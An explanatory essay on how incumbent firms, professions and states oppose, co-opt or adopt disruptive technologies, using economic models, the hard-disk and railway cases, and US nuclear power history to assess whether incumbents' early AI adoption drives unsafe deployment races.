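# How incumbent firms and states respond to disruptive technologies, and what this means for AI deployment

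## What are incumbents, and how can they respond to a disruptive technology?

An incumbent is a firm, profession or state whose income or power depends on arrangements that a new technology would change. A bank with a thousand branches is an incumbent when online banking arrives, and notaries are incumbents when software can draft contracts. An entrant is a firm that comes into a market with no established business there to protect. A firm can move from one position to the other. Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are the standard examples of incumbents in computing, but *Coopting Disruption* (Lemley and Wansley, 2024) points out that each of them grew by selling a technology that displaced earlier leaders.

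Incumbents influence whether a new technology spreads because they control much of what it needs: customers, capital, distribution, licences and, in the case of states, the law. With artificial intelligence (AI), their conduct has also become a safety issue. One worry is that established companies and governments are adopting AI so early that they speed up a race in which everybody releases too soon. The opposite view is that incumbents naturally slow this race.

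A disruptive technology, in the broad sense, is any technology that threatens incumbents' income or power. Clayton Christensen, the management scholar who made the phrase famous, used it more narrowly for a product that starts out inferior by the standards of incumbents' existing customers and improves until it wins them over. Nuclear power fits only the broad sense, because it threatened coal producers' sales but supplied the same electricity. A technology can be disruptive in the broad sense even if the threat comes to little. For example, Birkinshaw (2023), in *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies*, recalls a leading observer's 1996 prediction that the internet would tear banking apart, but the big banks are still there.

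Deploying a technology means putting it into real use, as distinct from developing it. Early adoption is the use or sale of a technology before experience has shown how it performs and fails at that scale. Deployment is unsafe if a company or government releases or uses a technology with known defects, or before anyone has done the checks that were available and expected at the time. For AI, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a fair idea of these checks: testing a system's safety and security during development, studying its likely social effects before release, and delaying release until the results are in. A deployment can be unsafe by this definition without causing harm, and a careful one can still hurt people, so the number of accidents is only indirect evidence of how much care anyone took.

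### Oppose, co-opt, adopt

Incumbents can respond in three broad ways, by opposing, co-opting or adopting the technology. Opposing it means blocking or slowing it, as hotel owners do when they press a city council to cap short-term lets through Airbnb. Co-opting it means gaining control of it, or of its makers and rules, as News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's newspaper and television group, did when it bought the social network Myspace in the mid-2000s (it sold Myspace in 2011). Adopting it means using or selling it oneself, as high-street banks did when they built their own online services. Birkinshaw followed 58 leading firms in six industries from 1990 to 2020. All the retail banks in his sample were online before 2000, and all kept prospering while most online-only banks failed. The newspapers he studied went online just as fast but did much worse. He attributes the difference largely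 to regulation, because a banking licence more or less guaranteed the business of taking deposits and lending, and nothing comparable protected the news.

The categories overlap a little. A company that buys a start-up may sell the start-up's product, which is adoption, or may move its engineers to other work and let the product fade. Lemley and Wansley use "coopting" for a whole pattern of conduct by the technology giants: investing in start-ups, rationing their access to data and networks, seeking rules that burden them, and buying those that become a threat. A request for regulation can be opposition, if the rule would keep the technology off the market, or co-opting, if the rule would allow the technology but only those who can afford to comply could offer it.

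Incumbents can also do very little. Birkinshaw found that in the years up to 2005, most incumbents in pharmaceuticals, electricity and carmaking put more money into what they already did well and made small investments in the new technology. Incumbents that respond this way put hardly any pressure on their rivals, so a lack of opposition doesn't always mean that they have adopted the technology.

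One firm can go through all three responses. The German media group Bertelsmann did so with online music in about two years. Its record company BMG joined the lawsuit that the major labels brought in December 1999 against Napster, a service through which people swapped songs for free. In October 2000 Bertelsmann broke with the other labels and offered Napster a loan, with an option on a stake, to turn it into a paid service. By the end of 2001 it was selling music online through MusicNet, a subscription venture it owned jointly with other companies. Disney took longer to respond to the internet and changed direction more than once. According to Birkinshaw, it made large purchases in 1998, lost $800 million when it closed or sold them in 2001, retreated into film-making for a long time, and launched its own streaming service in 2019. A statement such as "Disney adopted streaming" therefore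 needs a date to be useful as evidence.

### Who the incumbents are in AI

Writing about AI often runs together three kinds of incumbent with quite different things at stake.

- **Large technology companies that sell AI**, such as Google and Microsoft. They have existing products that AI could improve or replace. Google, for instance, sells a chatbot that can answer questions people would otherwise have typed into its search engine.
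- **Established companies that use AI**, such as banks, insurers, hospitals and publishers. They mostly buy models or build on them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) draws the same line between "developers" upstream, which supply general-purpose models, and "deployers" downstream, which adapt those models for end users.
- **States**, which regulate AI, buy it and compete with one another over it. Those roles can collide. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites both an agreement between the AI company OpenAI and the US Department of War and a lawsuit by its rival Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk.

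Unsafe deployment looks different for each kind of incumbent. A seller might release a model with a known flaw to millions of people. A hospital might rely on a diagnostic tool that nobody has tested on its own patients, and an army might connect a system to weapons before its officers understand how it fails. Evidence about one kind of incumbent is a weak guide to the others. Insurers can be slow to respond, for example, while Google is not.

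The kinds also overlap. Alphabet sells its Gemini models and builds them into its own office software. It also owns about 13.7% of Anthropic, a competitor, and Amazon owns about 14.7%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*. Shareholders of that size gain when a rival succeeds, so these companies are not simply racing to beat each other.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the awkward cases. In 2022 they were entrants by any test. OpenAI had started as a non-profit and a counterweight to Google, as Lemley and Wansley recall in *How Big Tech Is Killing Innovation*, and it had next to no established business to protect when it released ChatGPT that November. Four years later the two companies have a great deal to protect. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, gives revenue for the third quarter of 2026 of $17 billion for Anthropic and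 $10 billion for OpenAI, and $107 billion as the sum that Anthropic raised from its stock market debut and a private placement. (The revenue figures are not quite comparable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* explains that Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI leaves out the partners' share.)

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine. This made it the first AI assistant in the most closely supervised tier of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

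For other purposes, OpenAI and Anthropic are still newcomers. In a working paper for the American Antitrust Institute, Alexandros Kazimirov treats AI model developers as emerging firms that threaten the technology giants, and asks whether some of the giants' deals with these developers amount to co-opting them. OpenAI and Anthropic are also plainly entrants in consulting, where both have set up advisory businesses with private-equity backing.

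Whether a firm is an incumbent depends on the market, and the market should be named before looking at the evidence, because anyone who chooses the label afterwards can reach either conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic are incumbents in the market for AI models but entrants in search, office software or consulting. If a hurried release by OpenAI counts as an incumbent's haste, then incumbents are driving the race almost by definition, but if it counts as an entrant's, Google and Microsoft may only be reacting.

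### The claim and its rival

The claim that incumbents' early adoption leads to unsafe deployment is a chain of three links:

1. **Adoption.** Incumbents use or sell AI early.
2. **Pressure.** Their adoption raises the competitive pressure on others, who then release or adopt sooner than they otherwise would.
3. **Care.** Under that pressure companies and states cut back their checks, and some of what they deploy is unsafe.

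A deployment race is a contest in which each party moves sooner because it expects its rivals to do so. Most of the writing on AI races concerns how this pressure affects the care that developers take. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says bluntly that competition systematically undermines spending on safety wherever speed brings a decisive advantage. Askell and colleagues had explained why in 2019. Careful development takes time and money, and a company loses most by it when being first is worth a lot. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful, but a company that is careful alone may lose its place, so each is less careful than it would like to be.

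They acknowledged that this assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first. Latecomers have advantages too, since they can borrow the leader's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer. Birkinshaw's history gives some support to this doubt, since none of the early movers among the film studios, newspapers and banks gained a significant advantage from moving quickly. The claim could still hold, because a race requires only that competitors believe there is an advantage to being first. Birkinshaw also found that "fear of missing out" helped drive acquisitions by newspapers and banks.

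Others argue that incumbents slow a new technology down because they have more to lose than entrants. A new product may displace profits that the incumbent already earns, which economists call the replacement effect. An established company also has a reputation to protect, is already known to regulators, and has enough assets to be worth suing. Lemley and Wansley add that decisions in large companies pass through a single point of veto, which encourages them to avoid risk. Askell and colleagues accept that a company has good reason to be careful if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for decades. But they doubt that this is enough for AI, since buyers can seldom judge for themselves how safe a complex model is.

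Fast progress in AI may itself be a reason to delay full deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a limited pilot, or wait. If a system installed today would capture only a small share of later improvements, expecting faster progress makes full deployment now less attractive. A pilot remains attractive because it teaches the firm things about its own organisation that it cannot buy. Above a certain level of modularity, however, the firm can upgrade easily enough that immediate full deployment is the better choice. The result is theoretical, but it shows how a boom in AI experiments could coincide with rather slow commitment to full deployment.

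For the adoption link, then, the useful evidence is the date and the depth of use, separately for each kind of incumbent and alongside entrants in the same market. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large American companies on what they tell investors in their annual reports, and its scale keeps firms that are exploring or piloting AI apart from those further along. In 2025 only 21% of the companies reached one of the top two scores. A survey that asked simply whether a company "uses AI" would give a much more hurried impression. (Annual reports have their own weakness, since companies choose what to put in them.)

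Pressure is the hardest link to establish. Companies often move together because the technology has become good enough or cheap enough for all of them, so one company's move may not have caused the next. Competition is also only one influence on adoption. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) lists eight, including the supply of skilled workers and the return a firm expects. Even when competition is the cause, it may come from an entrant rather than an incumbent. Birkinshaw, for example, attributes the established carmakers' turn to battery-powered cars after 2010 to Tesla. Persuasive evidence would show that a company brought its timetable forward after an incumbent's move, with documents or testimony that give the move as the reason. There would also have to be reason to doubt that an entrant would have forced the same change a few months later.

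Evidence for the care link would be checks that shrank as pressure grew, compared with what was normal at the time. Formal models simplify this a good deal. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, a "safe" player always follows precautions and an "unsafe" one ignores them completely, whereas a real company is more likely to skip one test in ten. Experiments can at least show how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved the player ahead faster, but it raised that player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. Falling behind pushed participants towards the unsafe choice. If companies behave the same way, even a careful incumbent that adopts early could cause harm by pushing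 the rivals it overtakes to take more risks. However, the setback in the experiment fell on the player who had taken the risk, while much of the harm from a badly tested AI system would fall on other people.

If the rival claim is right, incumbents should release later than entrants with equally capable systems, test for longer, and withdraw faulty products sooner. If AI sellers hurry while banks and hospitals hold back, neither claim is right about incumbents in general, and the question becomes whether the cautious buyers can slow the sellers down.

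## Why does one incumbent fight a new technology while another buys or builds it?

The banks and newspapers Birkinshaw studied moved online quickly, while most of the drug and electricity companies responded to new technology by spending more on what they already did well. The difference depends partly on whether a company would lose more by adopting the new technology or by staying put. Economists have analyzed this choice most fully for a monopolist deciding whether to develop a new technology, and they find that the decision depends on whether the monopolist thinks someone else is about to develop it.

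### A monopolist with and without a rival

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 with its present technology and would earn 150 with a new one. If an entrant gets the new technology instead, the two firms compete. The entrant then earns 60, and the monopolist, still using the old technology, earns 40.

If the monopolist expects no rival, it gains only 50 from the new technology, because it would replace a profit of 100 with one of 150. An entrant has no existing profit to replace, so it gains 60. The entrant therefore has the stronger incentive, even though it would earn much less from the technology than the monopolist would. This argument, known as the replacement effect, comes from Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). It depends on the monopolist being safe from competition. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's (2006) survey of the research, points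 out that Arrow's monopolist faces no competition even for the new product, so it can ignore the technology and go on earning 100.

Gilbert and his fellow economist David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, a monopolist and an entrant bid for the patent on the new technology, and the higher bidder gets it. If the monopolist loses, its profit falls to 40, so winning is worth 150 − 40 = 110. The entrant will still pay no more than 60, so the monopolist outbids it. The monopolist's old profit of 100 doesn't affect its bid, because it can't keep that profit whether it wins or loses.

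The technology is the same in both cases, and only the monopolist's belief about a rival has changed. Even a weak belief can make the technology worth more to the monopolist than to the entrant. If the monopolist puts the chance that a rival will otherwise get the technology at p, its expected gain from moving first is 50 + 60p, which exceeds the entrant's 60 once p is above one in six. If development costs 80, a monopolist that feels safe won't develop the technology, but one that thinks a rival is more likely than not to get it will. An entrant with the same costs would never spend 80 to earn 60, so a monopolist that misjudges its rivals could spend the money to preempt a threat that doesn't exist.

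In general, winning is worth the monopoly profit minus the profit in competition to the incumbent, while the entrant will bid up to its own profit in competition. The incumbent can therefore match or beat any bid from the entrant if the monopoly profit is at least the sum of the two firms' profits in competition. Here 150 is well above 60 + 40. The condition normally holds because competition pushes prices down and leaves less profit to share.

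The monopolist and the entrant would bid the same amount for a drastic innovation, one so good that the old technology no longer limits what the new one's owner can charge. If the entrant won, it would earn the full 150 and the old monopolist would earn nothing, so both would bid up to 150. A monopolist is therefore especially keen to outbid entrants when the new technology would hurt its business without destroying it.

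### How far the pre-emption result reaches

Gilbert acknowledges that the result depends on many assumptions. The highest spender must be nearly certain to win the patent, and the patent must keep out everything except the old technology. There must be no other way into the market, and the incumbent must have no competitors in the old technology. An entrant that wins must also be unable to sell the incumbent exclusive rights afterwards. Hardly any of these assumptions hold for AI models, where several companies have reached similar capabilities by separate routes. An AI company that moves early may get ahead, but it can't expect to keep the others out of the market.

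*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) challenged the assumption that research spending guarantees an invention. In its model, spending only raises the chance of one, and the incumbent invests less than the challenger, so it gets the patent less than half the time. The replacement effect applies again because, until somebody succeeds, the incumbent keeps collecting its old profit, which its own success would end. According to Gilbert, the incumbent invests less in the case of drastic innovations and some lesser ones. But he says that if the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, it isn't hard to construct examples in which the incumbent spends more than twice as much as the entrant.

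In other models, past effort affects a company's chance of winning, which bears on the claim that one company's haste speeds up the rest. If experience counts and luck plays little part, a company far enough ahead can guarantee that it will win, and its rivals do best to drop out. Gilbert compares the leader to a yacht that only has to block the wind of the boats behind it. When luck matters more, a company that is behind may still catch up, and in Ulrich Doraszelski's simulations it sometimes spends more than the leader, which can rely on what it already knows. An incumbent's early start can therefore make others hurry or give up, depending on whether they think they can still catch it.

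The points above concern inventions that somebody can own. If anyone can buy or copy the technology, firms have no exclusive rights to compete for, and their size matters more. Software that saves £1 per customer is worth £10 million to a bank with ten million customers and £50,000 to a bank with 50,000. Gilbert finds moderate support in the empirical studies for the idea that cost-saving innovations are more profitable for large firms, but little evidence that monopoly encourages new products. Size is therefore a reason for established companies that mostly buy AI to cut costs to adopt it.

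A seller of products can also reduce the replacement effect by keeping the old product on sale. A publisher, for example, can sell hardbacks to readers who will pay for them and e-books to the rest. Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey showed that a monopolist able to separate its customers this way can gain more from a new product than an entrant selling only the new one. This advantage disappears if the new product makes the old one worthless.

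These models are of limited use for understanding unsafe deployment because they concern research spending, and a company may be eager to own a technology but in no hurry to release it. Gilbert's survey expressly excludes the adoption of technology.

### Buying a technology in order to bury it

An incumbent that loses the contest for a patent can still buy the winner. In the example, the two firms earn a total of 100 if they compete, but a single owner would earn 150. The incumbent would pay up to 110 for exclusive rights and the entrant would accept anything above 60, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between. Salant (1982), in a comment on Gilbert and Newbery's article, raised this possibility as an objection to the pre-emption result, since an incumbent that can buy later has less reason to invent first.

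The monopolist may buy the new technology and not use it, which economists call shelving. Suppose switching to the new technology would cost the monopolist 70, more than the extra 50 it would earn, so it keeps its old technology. Stopping the entrant is still worth 60 to it, because entry would cut its profit from 100 to 40, and an entrant with any set-up costs can't afford to pay that much. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) trace the idea to Gilbert and Newbery, who showed that a monopolist will take out patents that it neither uses nor licenses if they cost less than the profit they protect.

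*Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, tests whether drug companies buy potential competitors' projects in order to shut them down. It follows more than 16,000 drug projects begun by more than 4,000 companies. Because companies also drop many drugs for good reasons, the study compares acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products, in the disease they treated and the way they worked, with acquired projects that did not. Buyers were less likely to continue the overlapping ones. The difference was greatest where the buyer had the most profit to protect, because it faced little competition or its own patent still had a long time to run. The study conservatively estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions. A suspicious number of these deals were just small enough to avoid review by the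 competition authorities.

This is good evidence that incumbents sometimes buy a technology to stop it, but also evidence that they usually don't. The drug industry is a likely place to find such purchases, because a patent covers a particular molecule that rivals can't easily recreate. If a software company buys a start-up and closes its product, a near copy may be on sale within months, so the purchase is less likely to stop the technology.

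### Assets that an entrant lacks

Whether the entrant really would take 60 also depends on who owns the assets needed to make money from the invention. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the management scholar David Teece called these complementary assets, and they include factories, distribution and after-sales service. He argued that inventors so often lose out to imitators because, when an invention is easy to copy and these assets are hard to get, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets. EMI, a British music and electronics company, brought out the CT scanner in the early 1970s. It competed with companies such as General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment, and within a decade EMI had left the business.

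Teece distinguished general-purpose assets, which an entrant can hire, from specialised ones, which it can't easily buy. For example, an online bank can rent computers from anybody, but it needs its own banking licence. The newspapers Birkinshaw discusses had no comparable asset to protect them from entrants.

Strong complementary assets give an incumbent less reason to move first. Suppose the entrant in the example has the better technology but nobody to distribute it, so that it earns only 20 and the incumbent keeps 90. Moving first is now worth 150 − 90 = 60 to the incumbent, down from 110. It can wait, let entrants make the early mistakes, and come in when the technology is ready. The same assets let it reach many users quickly once it does move. A company that already has a billion users can deliver a faulty product to all of them in an afternoon, while a start-up would have to find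 its users one at a time.

### Customers, and conflict inside the firm

The monopolist in these models understands the new technology and calculates whether adopting it would be profitable. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) describes well-run companies that use the wrong criteria, because they listen to their best customers and invest where margins are highest. A disruptive product, in Christensen's narrower sense, does badly on both counts, since those customers think it inferior and the market for it is small or doesn't exist yet. Each decision to turn it down is sensible, but the product improves faster than the main customers' needs grow. By the time it is good enough for them, the entrants selling it have years of experience.

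Christensen's best-known case is the hard disk. Each new generation of drives was smaller and at first stored less. Seagate, which led the market for the 5.25-inch drives used in desktop computers, had working 3.5-inch drives in the mid-1980s. Its main customers weren't interested because they wanted more storage and didn't need smaller drives, so Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, founded by former Seagate employees, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers and soon became a serious competitor.

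In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory against the 77 cases in his first two books on the subject. They asked experts on each industry whether the incumbents had been steadily improving their products, had gone beyond what customers needed, could have responded, and had failed because of the disruption. The experts confirmed all four conditions in only seven cases, or 9%. The test is strict, since a case that meets three of the conditions counts as not fitting, but this is still a poor result for a theory's own examples. Some of the incumbents could not have done much about the new technology, and others never failed.

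Christensen and the economists mostly treat a company as having one set of interests. In *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies*, Gans models a company with two divisions, one that gains from the new technology and one that loses. If the head of the company disappoints a division, that division retaliates by working less well. Gans shows that such politics can cause too much adoption, not just the slow adoption that managers often expect.

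Suppose a company earns 100, with 60 from division A and 40 from division B. A new technology would reduce A's profit to 40 and raise B's to 55. Total profit would fall to 95, so on that basis the company shouldn't adopt it. But suppose also that the division that loses the decision can hurt the company. A can cost it 20% of the profit A loses if the technology is adopted, and B can cost it 80% of the profit B misses if it is refused. Adopting then leaves the company with 95 − 4 = 91, and refusing leaves it with 100 − 12 = 88. The company adopts a technology that makes it poorer because the division that wants it can do more damage. If both divisions could do damage in the same proportion, the dispute would cost the company money but wouldn't change its decision.

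There are real cases that look like each kind of mistake. IBM set the standard for personal computers but eventually left the business, after a long conflict between that business and the part of the company that sold large systems. Encyclopaedia Britannica was the first encyclopaedia on the web, in 1995, but the venture failed because its own sales force opposed it. The video-rental chain Blockbuster launched the first internet video-on-demand service in the early 2000s, when too few homes had broadband. Gans warns that without a detailed company history like IBM's, nobody can tell whether internal pressure caused such early moves. The usual remedy, which Christensen recommended, is a separate unit for the new technology. IBM set one up for the personal computer but later reversed the decision.

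An AI team inside a bank or a publisher may have as much influence as Gans's division B. If so, the company could adopt AI early even with no competitor close to doing so, and an observer would easily mistake this for the effect of a race.

### Weighing the motives in one industry

Mitsuru Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) covers hard-disk makers' move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Entrants adopted the smaller drives faster than incumbents did, and the paper measures how much each of three possible explanations mattered. Incumbents might have been protecting their existing sales, they might have felt little need to pre-empt rivals, or they might have found the new drives more expensive to develop.

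Comparing incumbents with entrants can't separate these explanations, so Igami built a model in which each company decides every year whether to stay in the market, adopt the new drive or leave, while anticipating what the others will do. He chose the model's costs so that its companies behaved like the real ones, then changed one motive at a time. He found that incumbents had strong reasons to pre-empt rivals and considerably lower development costs than entrants. They still adopted the new drive more slowly, and their reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 57% of the gap.

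This study is the most direct test here of Arrow against Gilbert and Newbery, and it found that Arrow's effect was stronger in the disk drive industry. It also suggests that the disk makers Christensen studied were less blind than he thought, since much of their delay made financial sense. However, the estimate assumes that companies forecast their rivals' moves fairly well, and it comes from one product. Disk makers' new drives competed closely with their old ones, so the result may not apply to a hospital that buys diagnostic software, which doesn't compete with anything the hospital sells.

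### When the incumbents write the rules

Firms have to take taxes and regulations more or less as they find them, but a ruling elite can change them. Frieden and Silve (2022), in *The political reception of innovations*, model an elite that owns the country's existing capital and also controls its taxes and its rules on who may enter a market. Somebody outside the elite comes up with an innovation, and the elite can do one of four things:

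- **appropriate** it, by taking it over and keeping competitors out;
- **encourage** it, with low taxes or even subsidies;
- **tax or regulate** it, and take a share of the proceeds;
- **block** it, if necessary with a tax so high that nobody can afford to supply it.

The elite maximises the sum of its income from capital, which an innovation may raise or lower, and its share of the tax that the innovators pay. Suppose an innovation would reduce the elite's income from capital by 30 and bring in 50 in tax. An elite that receives 80% of the tax revenue gains 40 and allows the innovation, while one that receives 40% gains only 20 and blocks it. An elite therefore has more reason to oppose a technology that reduces its income from capital when the country spends more of its tax revenue on the public.

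The choice between the four options depends on six features of the innovation.

| Feature | Effect on the elite's choice |
|---|---|
| Ease of copying | The elite can take over only what it is able to copy |
| Complement or rival to the elite's assets | The elite favours a complement and taxes or blocks a rival |
| Breadth of use | A broad innovation strengthens whichever reaction the elite already has |
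| Tied to a place or mobile | Owners can move a mobile innovation abroad, so the elite taxes it less and has more reason to take it over |
| Ease of concealment | Suppliers can go underground, which weakens both taxes and bans |
| Size of fixed costs | High costs mean few suppliers with large profits, which makes a takeover more attractive |

The features interact, and some results are less obvious than the table suggests. Frieden and Silve's 2021 manuscript analyzes the tax decision. An elite interested only in revenue would set the rate that raises the most money. If the innovation is a rival, the elite sets a higher rate and accepts less revenue to hold the innovation back. If it is a complement, the elite sets a lower rate. But if suppliers can easily hide, a high tax on a rival innovation does little to protect the elite's assets, so the elite might as well maximize revenue. An elite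 that receives all the tax revenue would rather have many competing suppliers than a monopoly of its own, because it can tax away what they earn.

Frieden and Silve apply the model to railways. The stakes were high because a railway affects nearly every business in a country, and a ban was easy to enforce because nobody can hide a railway or move it abroad. The outcome therefore depended on whether railways helped or hurt the elite's existing business. In Argentina, they helped the landowning elite by carrying its wheat and beef to ports for export. The government encouraged and sometimes subsidised investors. The first line opened in 1857, and by 1914 the network was about as extensive as Britain's. In China, railways threatened to bring foreign goods into markets from which the elite profited. The government tore up a demonstration line in Beijing in 1865. In 1876, foreign merchants opened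 ten miles of track near Shanghai, and an imperial viceroy had it dismantled within a year. By 1900, China had only 292 miles of railway.

The comparison illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because the two countries differ in many ways and it's easy to decide that railways competed with the Chinese elite's assets once we know that the government tore them up. Studies of many countries offer somewhat better support. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries more open to trade adopt new technologies more readily, and that countries whose politics favour narrow economic interests resist them more. Both findings fit the model, since an elite that exports or has money in many industries will find fewer innovations threatening, but they would also fit other explanations.

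The same elite can change its response as it learns. Countries with oil or copper often let foreign companies extract it at first and taxed the proceeds, because they couldn't extract it themselves. Once they had learned the technology, many nationalised the industry. A government that can't build its own advanced AI is in a similar position to those countries at the start. It can tax or regulate foreign suppliers, but it has nothing to take over, and the suppliers can serve other markets if its terms are too harsh. The model therefore gives little reason to expect such a government to slow AI down unless AI threatens something its elite owns.

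Frieden and Silve acknowledge that they leave out a good deal. They treat the elite as a single actor, so they don't cover conflicts within companies, like the one between divisions that Gans describes, or conflicts between business owners and politicians. They also leave out voters, although a government facing an election may worry more about taxi drivers than about the owners of capital. They discuss rulers' fear of losing power only briefly and don't discuss culture.

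They also say that the framework doesn't cover the technology of conflict well. This is a serious omission for AI, because the elite in the model has no foreign enemy. A government that expects a hostile state to acquire a weapon has to compare having the weapon with facing it. Its choice is much closer to that of Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist, which would pay up to 110 for something it would value at 50 if no rival could get it.

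## How did coal producers, utilities and equipment makers respond to nuclear power?

American coal producers stood to lose business from power stations, and they opposed nuclear power. Electric utilities could sell the same electricity whatever fuel they used, and most of them waited. Companies that made generating equipment could sell reactors, and the two largest pushed the technology so hard that they probably lost about a billion dollars.

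A nuclear power station makes steam to drive a turbine, as a coal-fired one does, but it gets its heat from splitting uranium atoms in a reactor. It costs more to build than a coal-fired station and less to fuel, so its ability to compete with coal in the 1960s depended largely on construction costs, which the industry measures per kilowatt of generating capacity. Nuclear power began as a government monopoly under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that made nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both promoting the new industry and regulating its safety.

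### Coal's opposition

Coal producers opposed federal money for reactors. The main attempt to provide it in the 1950s was the Gore-Holifield bill, which would have required the government to build large demonstration reactors. It failed in the House of Representatives by twelve votes in July 1956. Atomic Insights' *Senator Clinton Anderson on fossil fuel opposition to atomic energy*, a post on a blog that campaigns for nuclear power, mentions the vote in connection with the fossil-fuel lobby. But it quotes a history of the Atomic Energy Commission that also mentions amendments favoured by the Eisenhower administration, 27 Democrats who didn't vote and about as many who sided with the Republicans. Coal's lobbyists may have influenced some of these Democrats, but the vote count doesn't show how many.

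The evidence from the following decade is firmer. *Coal has levied blast against the MWD plant* (1966), a trade notice, reports that coal interests had been pressing the AEC since spring 1964 for a formal ruling on light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. They probably wanted the AEC to declare that these reactors had "practical value", a legal phrase with consequences for licensing. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of nuclear regulation, explains that the AEC was licensing commercial plants as research facilities. The AEC said it lacked the operating experience to find practical value, although it was also announcing that nuclear power had arrived. The research label spared utilities a review under competition law. Congress closed this loophole in December 1970, so the coal industry's complaint had some merit, even though it was clearly self-interested.

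Coal companies also sometimes cut their fuel prices when a utility was considering building a reactor, both for a new coal plant and for the utility's existing plants. A utility could therefore lower its fuel costs just by threatening to build a reactor.

Under President Nixon, coal company representatives met officials to discuss the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. According to the Nixon Foundation (2015), they didn't dispute that it could work or that consumers would benefit, but argued that it needed 25 to 30 years of research to protect the public. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted a programme of 10 to 12 years. The companies' safety argument wasn't just a pretext, because the AEC's own safety advisers had grave reservations about an early breeder in the 1950s.

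The fossil-fuel industry had a motive to oppose nuclear power and gave its opponents some help, but this is far from proof that the anti-nuclear movement depended on the industry's money. Some supporters of nuclear power claim that fossil-fuel money built the movement. Atomic Insights' *Smoking gun*, for instance, urges them to "follow the money" when they look at their opponents. Robert O. Anderson, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, helped to fund Friends of the Earth, a group opposed to nuclear power, when it started in 1969. But by then the opposition was more than a decade old. Three trade unions had fought the construction of a breeder reactor in Michigan all the way to the Supreme Court, which ruled against them in 1961, and by 1963 public protest was threatening a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California. Environmentalists also attacked coal for polluting the air,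 which made them unlikely allies for coal companies.

### Cautious utilities and eager suppliers

Most utilities held back from nuclear power in the 1950s because reactors were expensive and nobody knew how reliable or safe they would be. Walker describes utility executives as strongly averse to risk. They had good reason to be, because demand for electricity was doubling every ten years and they had met it profitably by making familiar equipment a little larger and more efficient each time. Only about seventy utilities were big enough to build a large nuclear plant. A handful, including Commonwealth Edison in Chicago and Consolidated Edison in New York, moved early.

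Utilities had no existing product that a reactor would displace. Waiting also carried little risk for them, because an entrant with a better reactor would still have had no power lines and no customers.

General Electric and Westinghouse had less to lose from nuclear power than the boiler makers did. They already supplied utilities with much of their electrical equipment, and by the early 1960s they were the only American makers of turbine-generators, the machines that turn steam into electricity. Nuclear plants needed turbine-generators too, and larger ones than coal plants did. The reactor replaced the boiler, which other companies made. The two boiler makers that went into the reactor business, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, sold far fewer reactors. By 1968 General Electric and Westinghouse had 77% of reactor orders.

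The replacement effect would predict this, but the two leaders also had a publicly funded head start. Westinghouse had developed submarine reactors for the Navy, and General Electric had run the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. By 1959 General Electric had 14,000 employees on nuclear projects, more than any other American company.

### The fixed-price contracts

By 1962 orders for reactors had stopped. Larger plants were expected to be cheaper per kilowatt, but utilities didn't want to take the financial risk of building them. Time magazine had earlier described a long dispute between the AEC, which preferred to wait for private companies to take the lead, and many members of Congress, who wanted to offer those companies generous subsidies. In 1962 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC earmarked $20 million to help with larger plants.

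According to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), Westinghouse won contracts for two subsidised nuclear plants, Connecticut Yankee in December 1962 and San Onofre in California the following month. Both were "turnkey" contracts, under which the supplier designs and builds the whole plant for a fixed price, obtains the licences, and hands it over ready to run. Even after the subsidy, the utilities were to pay about $180 per kilowatt, more than the $110 to $160 that a coal plant cost.

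In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for $132 per kilowatt with no AEC subsidy. The company hadn't won an order since 1961 and expected to lose money on this one. It bid partly to pre-empt Westinghouse, which also wanted the contract. The buyer, Jersey Central Power and Light, calculated that the plant would produce electricity more cheaply than a coal plant on the same site or beside a mine in Pennsylvania.

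The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told President Johnson that this was an economic breakthrough. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest American power companies, disagreed. He pointed out to Congress that General Electric had extrapolated its price from much smaller plants, and that competition for the contract had been unusually fierce.

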